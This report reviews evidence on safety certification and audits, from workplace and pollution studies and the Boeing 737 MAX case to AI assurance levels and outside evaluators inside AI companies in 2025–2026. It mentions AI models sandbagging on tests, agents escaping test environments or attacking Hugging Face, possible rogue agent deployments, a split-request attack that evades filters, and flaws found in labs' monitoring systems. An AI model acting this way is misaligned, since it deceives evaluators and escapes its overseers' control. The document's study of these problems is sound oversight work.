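A survey taken after certification would find three fewer injuries at certified firms than at uncertified ones. But the certified firms already had two fewer before anyone applied, so that part of the gap reflects selection. Comparing the certified firms only with their own earlier records would also overstate the effect. Their injuries fell by two, but injuries at uncertified firms fell by one over the same period. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves one injury, the estimated treatment effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

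The method works only if both groups would have changed equally without the certificate. To make that more plausible, researchers match each certified firm with uncertified ones with similar characteristics and a similar past record. Some match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with those characteristics would get certified. But they can match only on what is in their data. If a firm hires a new safety director who cuts injuries and applies for the certificate, researchers will attribute the drop in injuries to the certificate.

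### Quality and pollution certificates

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied what happened to employees when companies adopted ISO 9001, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the companies that survived, adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

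A quality standard deals mainly with the product, so a small effect on injuries isn't surprising. The survival result is harder to interpret, because owners who expect to close their company next year have little reason to pay for a certificate, and matching can't easily account for their expectations. The same problem applies to the faster growth that Terlaak and King found at certified factories.

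ISO 14001 is aimed more directly at the outcome that researchers measure. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed over 3,000 American facilities classed as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard has only weak monitoring and penalties. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and legal record and tried to account for the possibility that its performance had influenced its decision to seek certification. In a companion paper on nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) estimated that certified facilities also complied with the law better than they would have without certification.

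Other researchers have been less optimistic about environmental management systems. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) cites studies on both sides and notes that the vast majority of facilities with all or part of such a system don't have it certified by a third party. An "uncertified" facility may therefore be running much the same system as a certified one. If a study finds no difference between them, the system may be useless, or it may work equally well without the certificate.

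### Responsible Care, a programme without outside checks

During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

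The programme's codes contained over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. Companies sent the association their results every year, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size and type. The number of member firms grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members ran about a third of the facilities.

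Companies that polluted more than their size and sector would predict were more likely to be members. So were large and well-known companies, which had more reputation to lose. From 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members' rate of improvement hardly changed. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could point to real progress even though non-members were improving faster.

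The evidence that members improved more slowly is inconclusive. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, largely because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look more polluting. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement.

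They suggest that a shared code can hide differences between companies. Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from how each responds. Once every member can point to the same code, poor performers are harder to pick out, and they gain the most from joining. Edelman found a similar pattern among websites with an undemanding privacy seal.

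King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, with the American nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute has twice given the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox hypothesise that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who are well informed about each company. Responsible Care had no third-party certification before 2002.

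Facilities with ISO 14001 certificates face outside auditors. But the two studies can't show whether the audits explain the better results that Potoski and Prakash found, because the studies covered different industries and measured pollution differently.

### Safety management certificates

The closest parallel to certifying an AI developer's safety management is OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard that became the basis for today's ISO 45001. The certifier LRQA explains in its podcast *The Future in Focus* that certification doesn't require a firm to reach a particular level of safety performance.

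Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with government data on injuries at American workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They estimated that certification then reduced the number of cases by 20%, and the number that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

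The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Prioritizing people* (2022). Its matched comparison can't conclusively prove the benefits of certification, because the firms still chose whether to apply. But BSI, which sells certification, writes in the same publication that the research could "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard.

Danish researchers found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, but found no evidence that certification made them safer. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems between 2010 and 2018 with 12,297 similar workplaces that didn't. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification and was 15% lower three years after, a change that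 chance could easily explain. The rate for all reportable accidents didn't fall either.

Certification may still have helped in Denmark. A firm preparing for its first audit may repair machines and train staff long before it is certified. If the adopters did this more than two years before certification, the improvement would look like selection.

Results from Canada suggest that the effect of certification depends on the industry. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 Ontario firms that had earned a safety certificate, the Certificate of Recognition, with 310 that hadn't, using data for 2009 to 2020. Injuries that kept people off work fell by 28% relative to the uncertified firms. But injuries that didn't keep people off work were unchanged, and certification had no effect outside construction. The researchers warn that unmeasured differences between firms that sought certification and those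 that didn't could explain some of the gain in construction.

McLeod's *COR Evaluation Report*, on Alberta's Certificate of Recognition programme, found that firms with lower audit scores tended to have more injuries. McLeod concluded that the audits were good at identifying lower-risk firms but cautioned against inferring that certification had reduced the risk. Identifying lower-risk firms is still useful to buyers, especially if the certifier publishes the score as well as the pass.

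One result is more encouraging for frontier AI. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found that certification was followed by better safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability than expected. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that a failure in one part quickly affects others. A company running thousands of AI agents on connected computers arguably fits that description. But these manufacturers chose to be certified, so the doubts about selection apply here too.

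The workplace studies give more consistent evidence that safer firms seek certification than that certification makes firms safer. Buyers may well be able to use a safety certificate to identify safer firms, but a government that required every firm to get one might see a much smaller benefit.

### Inspections that firms didn't ask for

Randomly choosing which firms to examine can remove the selection problem. California's workplace safety regulator chooses some of its inspections at random from a list of eligible workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces it chose this way with 409 eligible workplaces it didn't choose.

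Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no discernible harm to sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or the firms' ability to stay in business.

Random selection matters because regulators often inspect workplaces after an accident or a complaint. Those workplaces start out worse than average, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one whether or not an inspector comes. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) says that standard comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms can therefore be highly inaccurate. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* reports that earlier studies disagreed, with some finding little or no link between inspections and injuries.

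The 9% reduction is smaller than the 20% that Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for certification, but it is more reliable evidence of cause and effect. However, it measures the effect of government inspections. A government inspector can impose penalties, and the firm can't choose the inspector or decline the visit. A voluntary audit might therefore achieve less, or it might achieve more because it involves reorganising the firm's whole approach to safety. Randomised evidence on private auditors is rare. The best-known experiment, in Gujarat, India, changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid.

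### The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that delegates

Government oversight can also depend heavily on the company it examines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft, but it authorises manufacturers' own employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need far more staff to replace them, but their salaries come from the manufacturers, such as Boeing, whose aircraft they check.

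The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, contributed to both crashes.

The FAA had treated the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it first certified in 1967 and amended the existing certificate, so how Boeing described MCAS mattered a great deal. According to Good Morning America, a House of Representatives investigation reached the preliminary conclusion that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

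The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, also criticized the process. They found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions even during recertification after the crashes.

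A February 2021 audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS (Centre for Aviation, *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes*, 2021). This is means-ends decoupling with fatal results, since an auditor who checked only whether the FAA and Boeing had followed the procedure could have found little wrong.

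The audit also concluded that Boeing's delegated staff were not "adequately independent" of the company, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, it was unclear whether the FAA could identify the next serious safety problem in Boeing's delegated unit.

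We can't conclude from one failure that delegation is worse than the alternatives. The DOT Office of Inspector General says that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, and the agency has delegated checks for decades. But the case shows how a regulator can lose track of a hazard when the company decides which changes are important enough to mention. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would have a similar problem if a developer presented a model with a dangerous new ability as a routine update.

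### What carries over to AI

Researchers could not repeat these studies for the most severe AI risks, because such harms are too rare to compare between groups of firms. By a standard rough calculation, a study needs about 350 accidents in an uncertified group and 280 in an equally large certified group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. King and Lenox had a milder form of this problem, because chemical accidents were too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. The researchers measured routine emissions instead.

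Researchers could also count AI developers' routine failures, such as users getting round a safeguard, agents breaking out of a test environment or staff skipping a promised test, and compare the numbers before and after an audit. But every developer would need to define and report these failures in the same way. King and Lenox studied American factories, which had to report their toxic emissions by law, and thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

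Fewer small failures might not mean a lower risk of large ones. In Ontario, certified firms reduced injuries that kept people off work but not minor injuries, so even two kinds of injury in the same firms can change independently. Similarly, an AI developer might reduce successful misuse of its chatbot while remaining just as likely to misjudge what an unreleased model can do.

There are also too few AI developers for a similar study. METR found twelve frontier safety frameworks to compare, whereas the workplace studies had hundreds of certified sites. Several of the largest AI developers already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which leaves few similar companies without one to compare them with.

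The pace of change also makes it harder to apply this evidence to AI developers. A guard fitted to a factory machine before the first audit may still protect workers three years later, when researchers measure the results. In that time, an AI developer replaces its models repeatedly and may rewrite its safety framework several times. Safeguards that worked on the audited model may fail on its successor, so a benefit measured during the first certification period might not last until the second.

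Finally, a factory saves money when fewer workers get hurt, as the lower compensation costs in California show. This gives managers a reason to keep up improvements after the auditor leaves. An AI developer would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe, so it has less financial reason to keep up its safety improvements.

The Californian experiment offers a method that could work even with few companies. A dozen developers are too few to randomise usefully, but a regulator could randomly choose which teams' safety tests an outside auditor will repeat, then compare how often those teams and the others overlook a dangerous ability. Because teams in the same company talk to one another, the other teams might also become more careful, and the comparison would then understate the auditor's effect.

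## Audit scope, access and levels of assurance

An auditor can repeat a developer's safety tests, get every result right and still leave outsiders with the wrong idea of the company. If the auditor examined one model, for example, readers may assume the result applies to all the company's models. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that one part of a company is treated as if it stood for the whole. They think AI companies are especially prone to it because many of their systems and decisions are private and change quickly, and because it is tempting to audit what is easiest to examine instead of what is most dangerous.

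### Four ways an accurate audit can mislead

Developers rarely run a single model. Besides the public chatbot, they may have research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions. An accurate audit of the chatbot can miss all of these, an error that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from OpenAI's internal testing, so an audit of the company's public products would not have covered them.

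The company can also change how a system behaves after the audit without changing the model, by altering its hidden instructions, content filters, tools or memory. Suppose evaluators try to get an assistant to help with a cyberattack, and a filter stops nearly every attempt. A month later, customers complain that the filter blocks harmless requests, so the company loosens it and lets the assistant run code. The model is the same and the evaluators' report is still online, but its main finding may now be false. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. The report can also be wrong about the public system if the evaluators tested a trial setup that never matched it.

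Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For instance, a model might refuse to write a program that steals passwords, but an attacker could open three separate chats and ask for a program that reads saved files, one that compresses them and one that sends them to another computer. Each request looks ordinary, so an auditor who tests one chat at a time would find nothing wrong. Testing a model by itself can also overstate the danger, since a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

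A company that protects its product well may still leave its model weights poorly protected. An auditor who looks only at the public service might find secure logins, limits on heavy use and good monitoring for abuse. These measures would not stop a thief from copying the weights from a training computer and running the model elsewhere without the safeguards. The danger is realistic, since Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

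One proposal is to make the whole company the main subject of auditing. Auditors would examine its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, meaning who makes which decisions and with what information. The hardware matters because a company that can't account for much of its computing power may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about. Governance affects how far auditors can trust everything else they read. An individual audit can still be narrow, but its report should state the assumptions needed to apply its findings to the whole company.

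A narrow scope can also make a legally required audit ineffective. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

### Compliance, adequacy and acceptable risk

An audit's conclusion also depends on the question that the auditor answers. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before employees use it. An auditor could ask three things:

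- Did the company run the tests when it said it would?
- Are the tests and safeguards good enough to catch and contain a dangerous model?
- Is the risk that remains acceptable?

A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Boeing 737 MAX approval followed the established procedure, but the procedure had gaps.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) deal with the first question in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They contrast a compliance review with an adequacy review, which asks whether a framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Stelling and colleagues answered part of the adequacy question by scoring twelve companies' written frameworks, but a full adequacy review would also look at what the companies do.

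Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on values, and auditors have no special authority on those. They can estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, but the people who would suffer the harm may want a lower risk than the company does. For example, an auditor might agree with a developer that its new model adds little to the danger from competitors' models, while a government might consider the combined danger intolerable.

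Compliance is the easiest of the three to check, but checking it still requires commitments that a company can break. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic would comply with that sentence whether or not it consulted anyone. They recommend replacing such clauses with conditions that trigger a definite action.

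They also describe how to turn a vague commitment into something a reviewer can check. For example, a company that aims to keep a model's safety case accurate after release could name two employees to monitor it, review the possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting about it after each release. Reviewers would then pick some of these controls at random and look for evidence that they exist. Staff could carry out all of these controls on schedule while the safety case was wrong, and a compliance review wouldn't detect that.

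Homewood and colleagues set out six choices for a company that commissions a compliance review and group the options into three packages.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with several specialists |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
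| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Publication | A statement that the review happened | The overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | A summary, with details for selected outsiders |
| If the company fails | No delay to its work | Some work waits until it complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until it complies in more key areas |
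| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Among possible reviewers, the Big Four accounting firms know how to review compliance and handle secrets, but have little expertise in frontier AI. Evaluation firms have that expertise but had no experience of compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Hiring both costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

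Under the minimalist package, the reviewers would read documents about how the company intends to run itself. They would see almost no evidence of whether the company follows those documents, yet it could truthfully announce an independent review. Homewood and colleagues still think both this package and the more ambitious one are reasonable places for a leading company to start. Outsiders would learn far more from the ambitious package, because the reviewers speak to staff and some of the company's work has to wait if it fails the review.

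### What auditors need to see

Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they send it inputs and read the outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, they can also examine its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Grey-box access lies between the two.

Auditors usually want more access than companies want to give. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access.

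How much extra access helped auditors depended on the task. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and computing power helped more than extra access. Access was decisive for catching a developer that reported the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. For detecting lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer of the model was crucial, but seeing more was not. When the lies were of a kind the auditor hadn't trained on, more computing power helped, but more access didn't always help.

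A company that refuses to share its model's internals could therefore sometimes offer more queries instead. But the first two experiments used small models the researchers had built, and in all three the researchers knew the right answers in advance. The experiments don't show how many extra queries would make up for the lack of internal access in a bioweapons test of a frontier model. They also didn't cover access to staff, logs or records, although the researchers say their method could extend to logs and documentation.

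Auditors also have to decide what to conclude when a company refuses access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives an AI system the lowest of four grades if auditors have too little access at any stage of its life. This rule stops a company from improving its grade by hiding its weakest area, but the lowest grade may then reflect secrecy, bad practice or both.

In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck gives an example of how marking companies down for disclosing little can make ratings less credible. Buck works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because the company disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind employees then found the ratings less credible. An assessor who makes a best guess instead avoids this problem, but then a company with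 unusually bad practices benefits from staying quiet. Reporting missing access separately from findings would at least let readers tell the two apart.

### Four levels of assurance

Since no audit can examine everything, Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state how much confidence it can support. They define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The table gives their description of each level and their January 2026 estimates of costs and dates.

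| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal information, interviews with key staff | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, safety cases, interviews across several departments | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams |
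| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, selective reporting of good results | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Abilities that only skilled testers bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment, secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Completely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
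| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Estimated readiness | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment soon | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment soon |

A higher assurance level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, not that the company is safer. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

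The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, auditors look for mistakes and carelessness and assume that the company isn't deceiving them. At AAL-2 they no longer rely on its word for most things. They repeat some of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. A company could probably still hide a secret project, and only the two higher levels aim to rule that out. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, because Brundage and colleagues think countries such as the United States and China might one day need to verify each other's safety standards.

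"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends that every frontier developer start with at least AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

Buck objects that their approach treats gathering facts and analysing evidence as parts of the same job. Finding out whether a model can write a working cyberattack takes different skills from judging whether the company's whole safety argument is sound. Buck thinks third parties should generate only a small share of the relevant facts, and companies should report the rest.

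A single grade also combines duration, access and breadth, though an assessment can rank high on one and low on another. In March 2026, METR placed one of its staff at Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). METR saw more of Anthropic's live systems than black-box testing allows, but the assessment was too short and narrow for AAL-2.

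The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack also fell short of AAL-2. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). But it covered only four weeks and one kind of risk, that of AI agents operating inside a company outside its control.

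By early December 2026, no developer or evaluator appears to have announced an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues had estimated when such audits would become possible, not when companies would agree to them, so their estimate could still be right. But the lack of announced audits suggests that technical readiness wasn't the only obstacle.

There is also no accepted minimum that would push companies to higher levels of assurance. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AEF-1 doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluation could therefore meet AEF-1 and fall well short of AAL-2. In California, a group of experts was due to advise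 the governor in November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### Why a developer might prefer a narrow audit

A narrow audit takes less staff time, reveals fewer secrets and is less likely to find something embarrassing. Secrecy is a serious concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work on site may come across sensitive information by accident, though companies can supervise them and limit what they take away.

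Broad audits can also create legal problems for a company. If reviewers document that it knew about a danger and did nothing, an injured person could use the report to argue that it was negligent. But a good report can protect a company by showing that it took reasonable care. Companies that expect good reports therefore have more reason to allow broad audits than companies that expect bad ones, provided that outsiders notice the difference.

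Readers may not notice differences in audit scope from a company's announcements. Suppose a fictional developer, Larch, can choose between a three-week test of one model and an eight-month audit of its safety practices. Either would let Larch truthfully make a weak or a strong claim.

| | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week test of one model | "An outside evaluator has tested our model." | "Evaluators with three weeks of black-box access found no evidence that this version can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack." |
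| Eight-month audit of safety practices | "Outside auditors have examined our safety practices." | "Auditors repeated 20 of our tests and got matching results in 19. We followed our release rules in all six of the decisions they checked." |

Outsiders learn almost nothing from the weak claims, because Larch could make them after a terrible result. The strong claim in the top row is informative, but only about one version of one model and one danger. From the strong claim in the bottom row, a customer can also learn something about how Larch is likely to handle its next model. Neither audit would justify saying that independent experts had found Larch's AI safe.

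If Larch commissioned the long audit but published only the weak claim, perhaps to protect its secrets, it would sound less impressive than a competitor that published the strong claim from a three-week test. Readers need to know the scope of each assessment to compare the two claims. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report state what evaluators assessed, their level of access, their time, money and computing power, and any conflicts of interest. An assurance level could summarize part of this information.

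In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) warns that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. A company benefits from this vagueness when it says only that it has had an "audit", which could mean anything from reading its organisation chart to years of inspection.

### What testing can't show

Even auditors with full access cannot rule out all risk by testing. If evaluators make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, a million attempts by the public would still produce nearly 10,000 successes. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the evaluators would need about three million attempts, all of them failures.

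This calculation also assumes that the evaluators' attempts resemble those of real attackers. Attackers may be more skilled, have more time or know a trick that nobody has tested, in which case more of the same tests won't help. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings.

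Broadening an audit's scope makes measurement harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting systems introduces more sources of variation into the final result. Auditors have to examine larger systems to avoid abstraction errors, but their measurements of those systems are less reliable. A narrower test may be more precise but answer a less important question.

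Models can also do worse on a test than they could in practice, because the testers may not know how to bring out an ability, or because the model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Conversely, a model may look better than it is if the developer trained it on the test questions. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers agree not to store or train on auditors' questions, and that auditors plant distinctive data in their tests so that they can later detect whether a model has learned from them. Sandbagging is harder to deal with, and they suggest that auditors look for it using access to a model's internals, starting at AAL-2.

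Brundage and colleagues say that even a sound audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years with yearly checks. They want auditors to check a part of a company more often if it changes faster. Deep reviews of governance and safety culture might take place once or twice a year. New models and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor the public system for changes in behavior.

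They also propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds, such as a particular model version and filter setting, and become invalid when those conditions change. If Larch's evaluators had tested its assistant with a strict filter, their report would lapse on the day Larch loosened the filter. Similarly, airlines and other aviation organisations have to apply for an amended certificate when their activities no longer match the one they hold.

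AI companies change their products far more often, and there is no consensus yet on how large a change should require a new review. Auditors would be reviewing constantly if every filter adjustment counted, but if only a new model did, Larch could loosen the filter, let the assistant run code and keep citing the old report.

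## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies in 2025 and 2026

An evaluator working inside an AI company can notice when engineers loosen a filter, while one who tests the model from outside usually can't. AI companies have only recently let outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but those teams mostly examined particular abilities, not how the company ran its own systems.

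### Two pilots in 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests for misaligned behaviour on each other's public models. According to Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues' *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), each company used the other's developer API, with some outer safety filters relaxed. Anthropic's testers couldn't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. To avoid misunderstandings, the companies shared their results with each other before publishing them in August.

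In Anthropic's half of the exercise, an agent built on Claude posed as a user in thousands of simulated conversations, and another Claude model scored the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, when their instructions encouraged them to. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models on most tests. Anthropic said it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's half.

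A competitor has a motive to find faults, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than praise from an evaluator who hopes for more work. But each company knew that the other was about to publish, which may have encouraged both to be gentle. Bowman and colleagues also warn that the scores depend heavily on which 250 opening scenarios Anthropic chose. The models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release.

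METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, published in October 2025, was closer to an audit. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act against human intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR checked their argument using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, and it tried to mark which of its conclusions relied on this private evidence. A review like this can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but it is much less able to detect lies, because the company supplies most of the evidence.

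### A reviewer that disagreed

Anthropic kept commissioning these reviews in 2026. METR (2026) read the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly, with some exceptions. METR also judged the redactions against four criteria, giving readers of the public version an outside opinion on what was missing. It published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the report.

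In May, METR published a much less favourable review. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the risk could still have been low. Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of 16 of its staff and from internal tests that the public couldn't see. After Anthropic revised its section on automated research, METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which does not cover whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private.

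The same question came up again in August, when Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR then spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, which outsiders had never seen.

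METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also reviewed the public and private versions of the August Risk Report and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

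The two figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the models' improvement with their past improvement, partly over a later period. METR said it might be overstating the acceleration, since benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks and real research often doesn't. Five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own research threshold. METR's work may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic had already promised its own analysis.

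Outsiders can check only some of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the more detailed estimates. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too.

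### Looking inside several companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told METR how their staff used the models. METR wrote private reports, and the companies approved what it made public. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

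Whether a company would notice such agents depends partly on its monitoring. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

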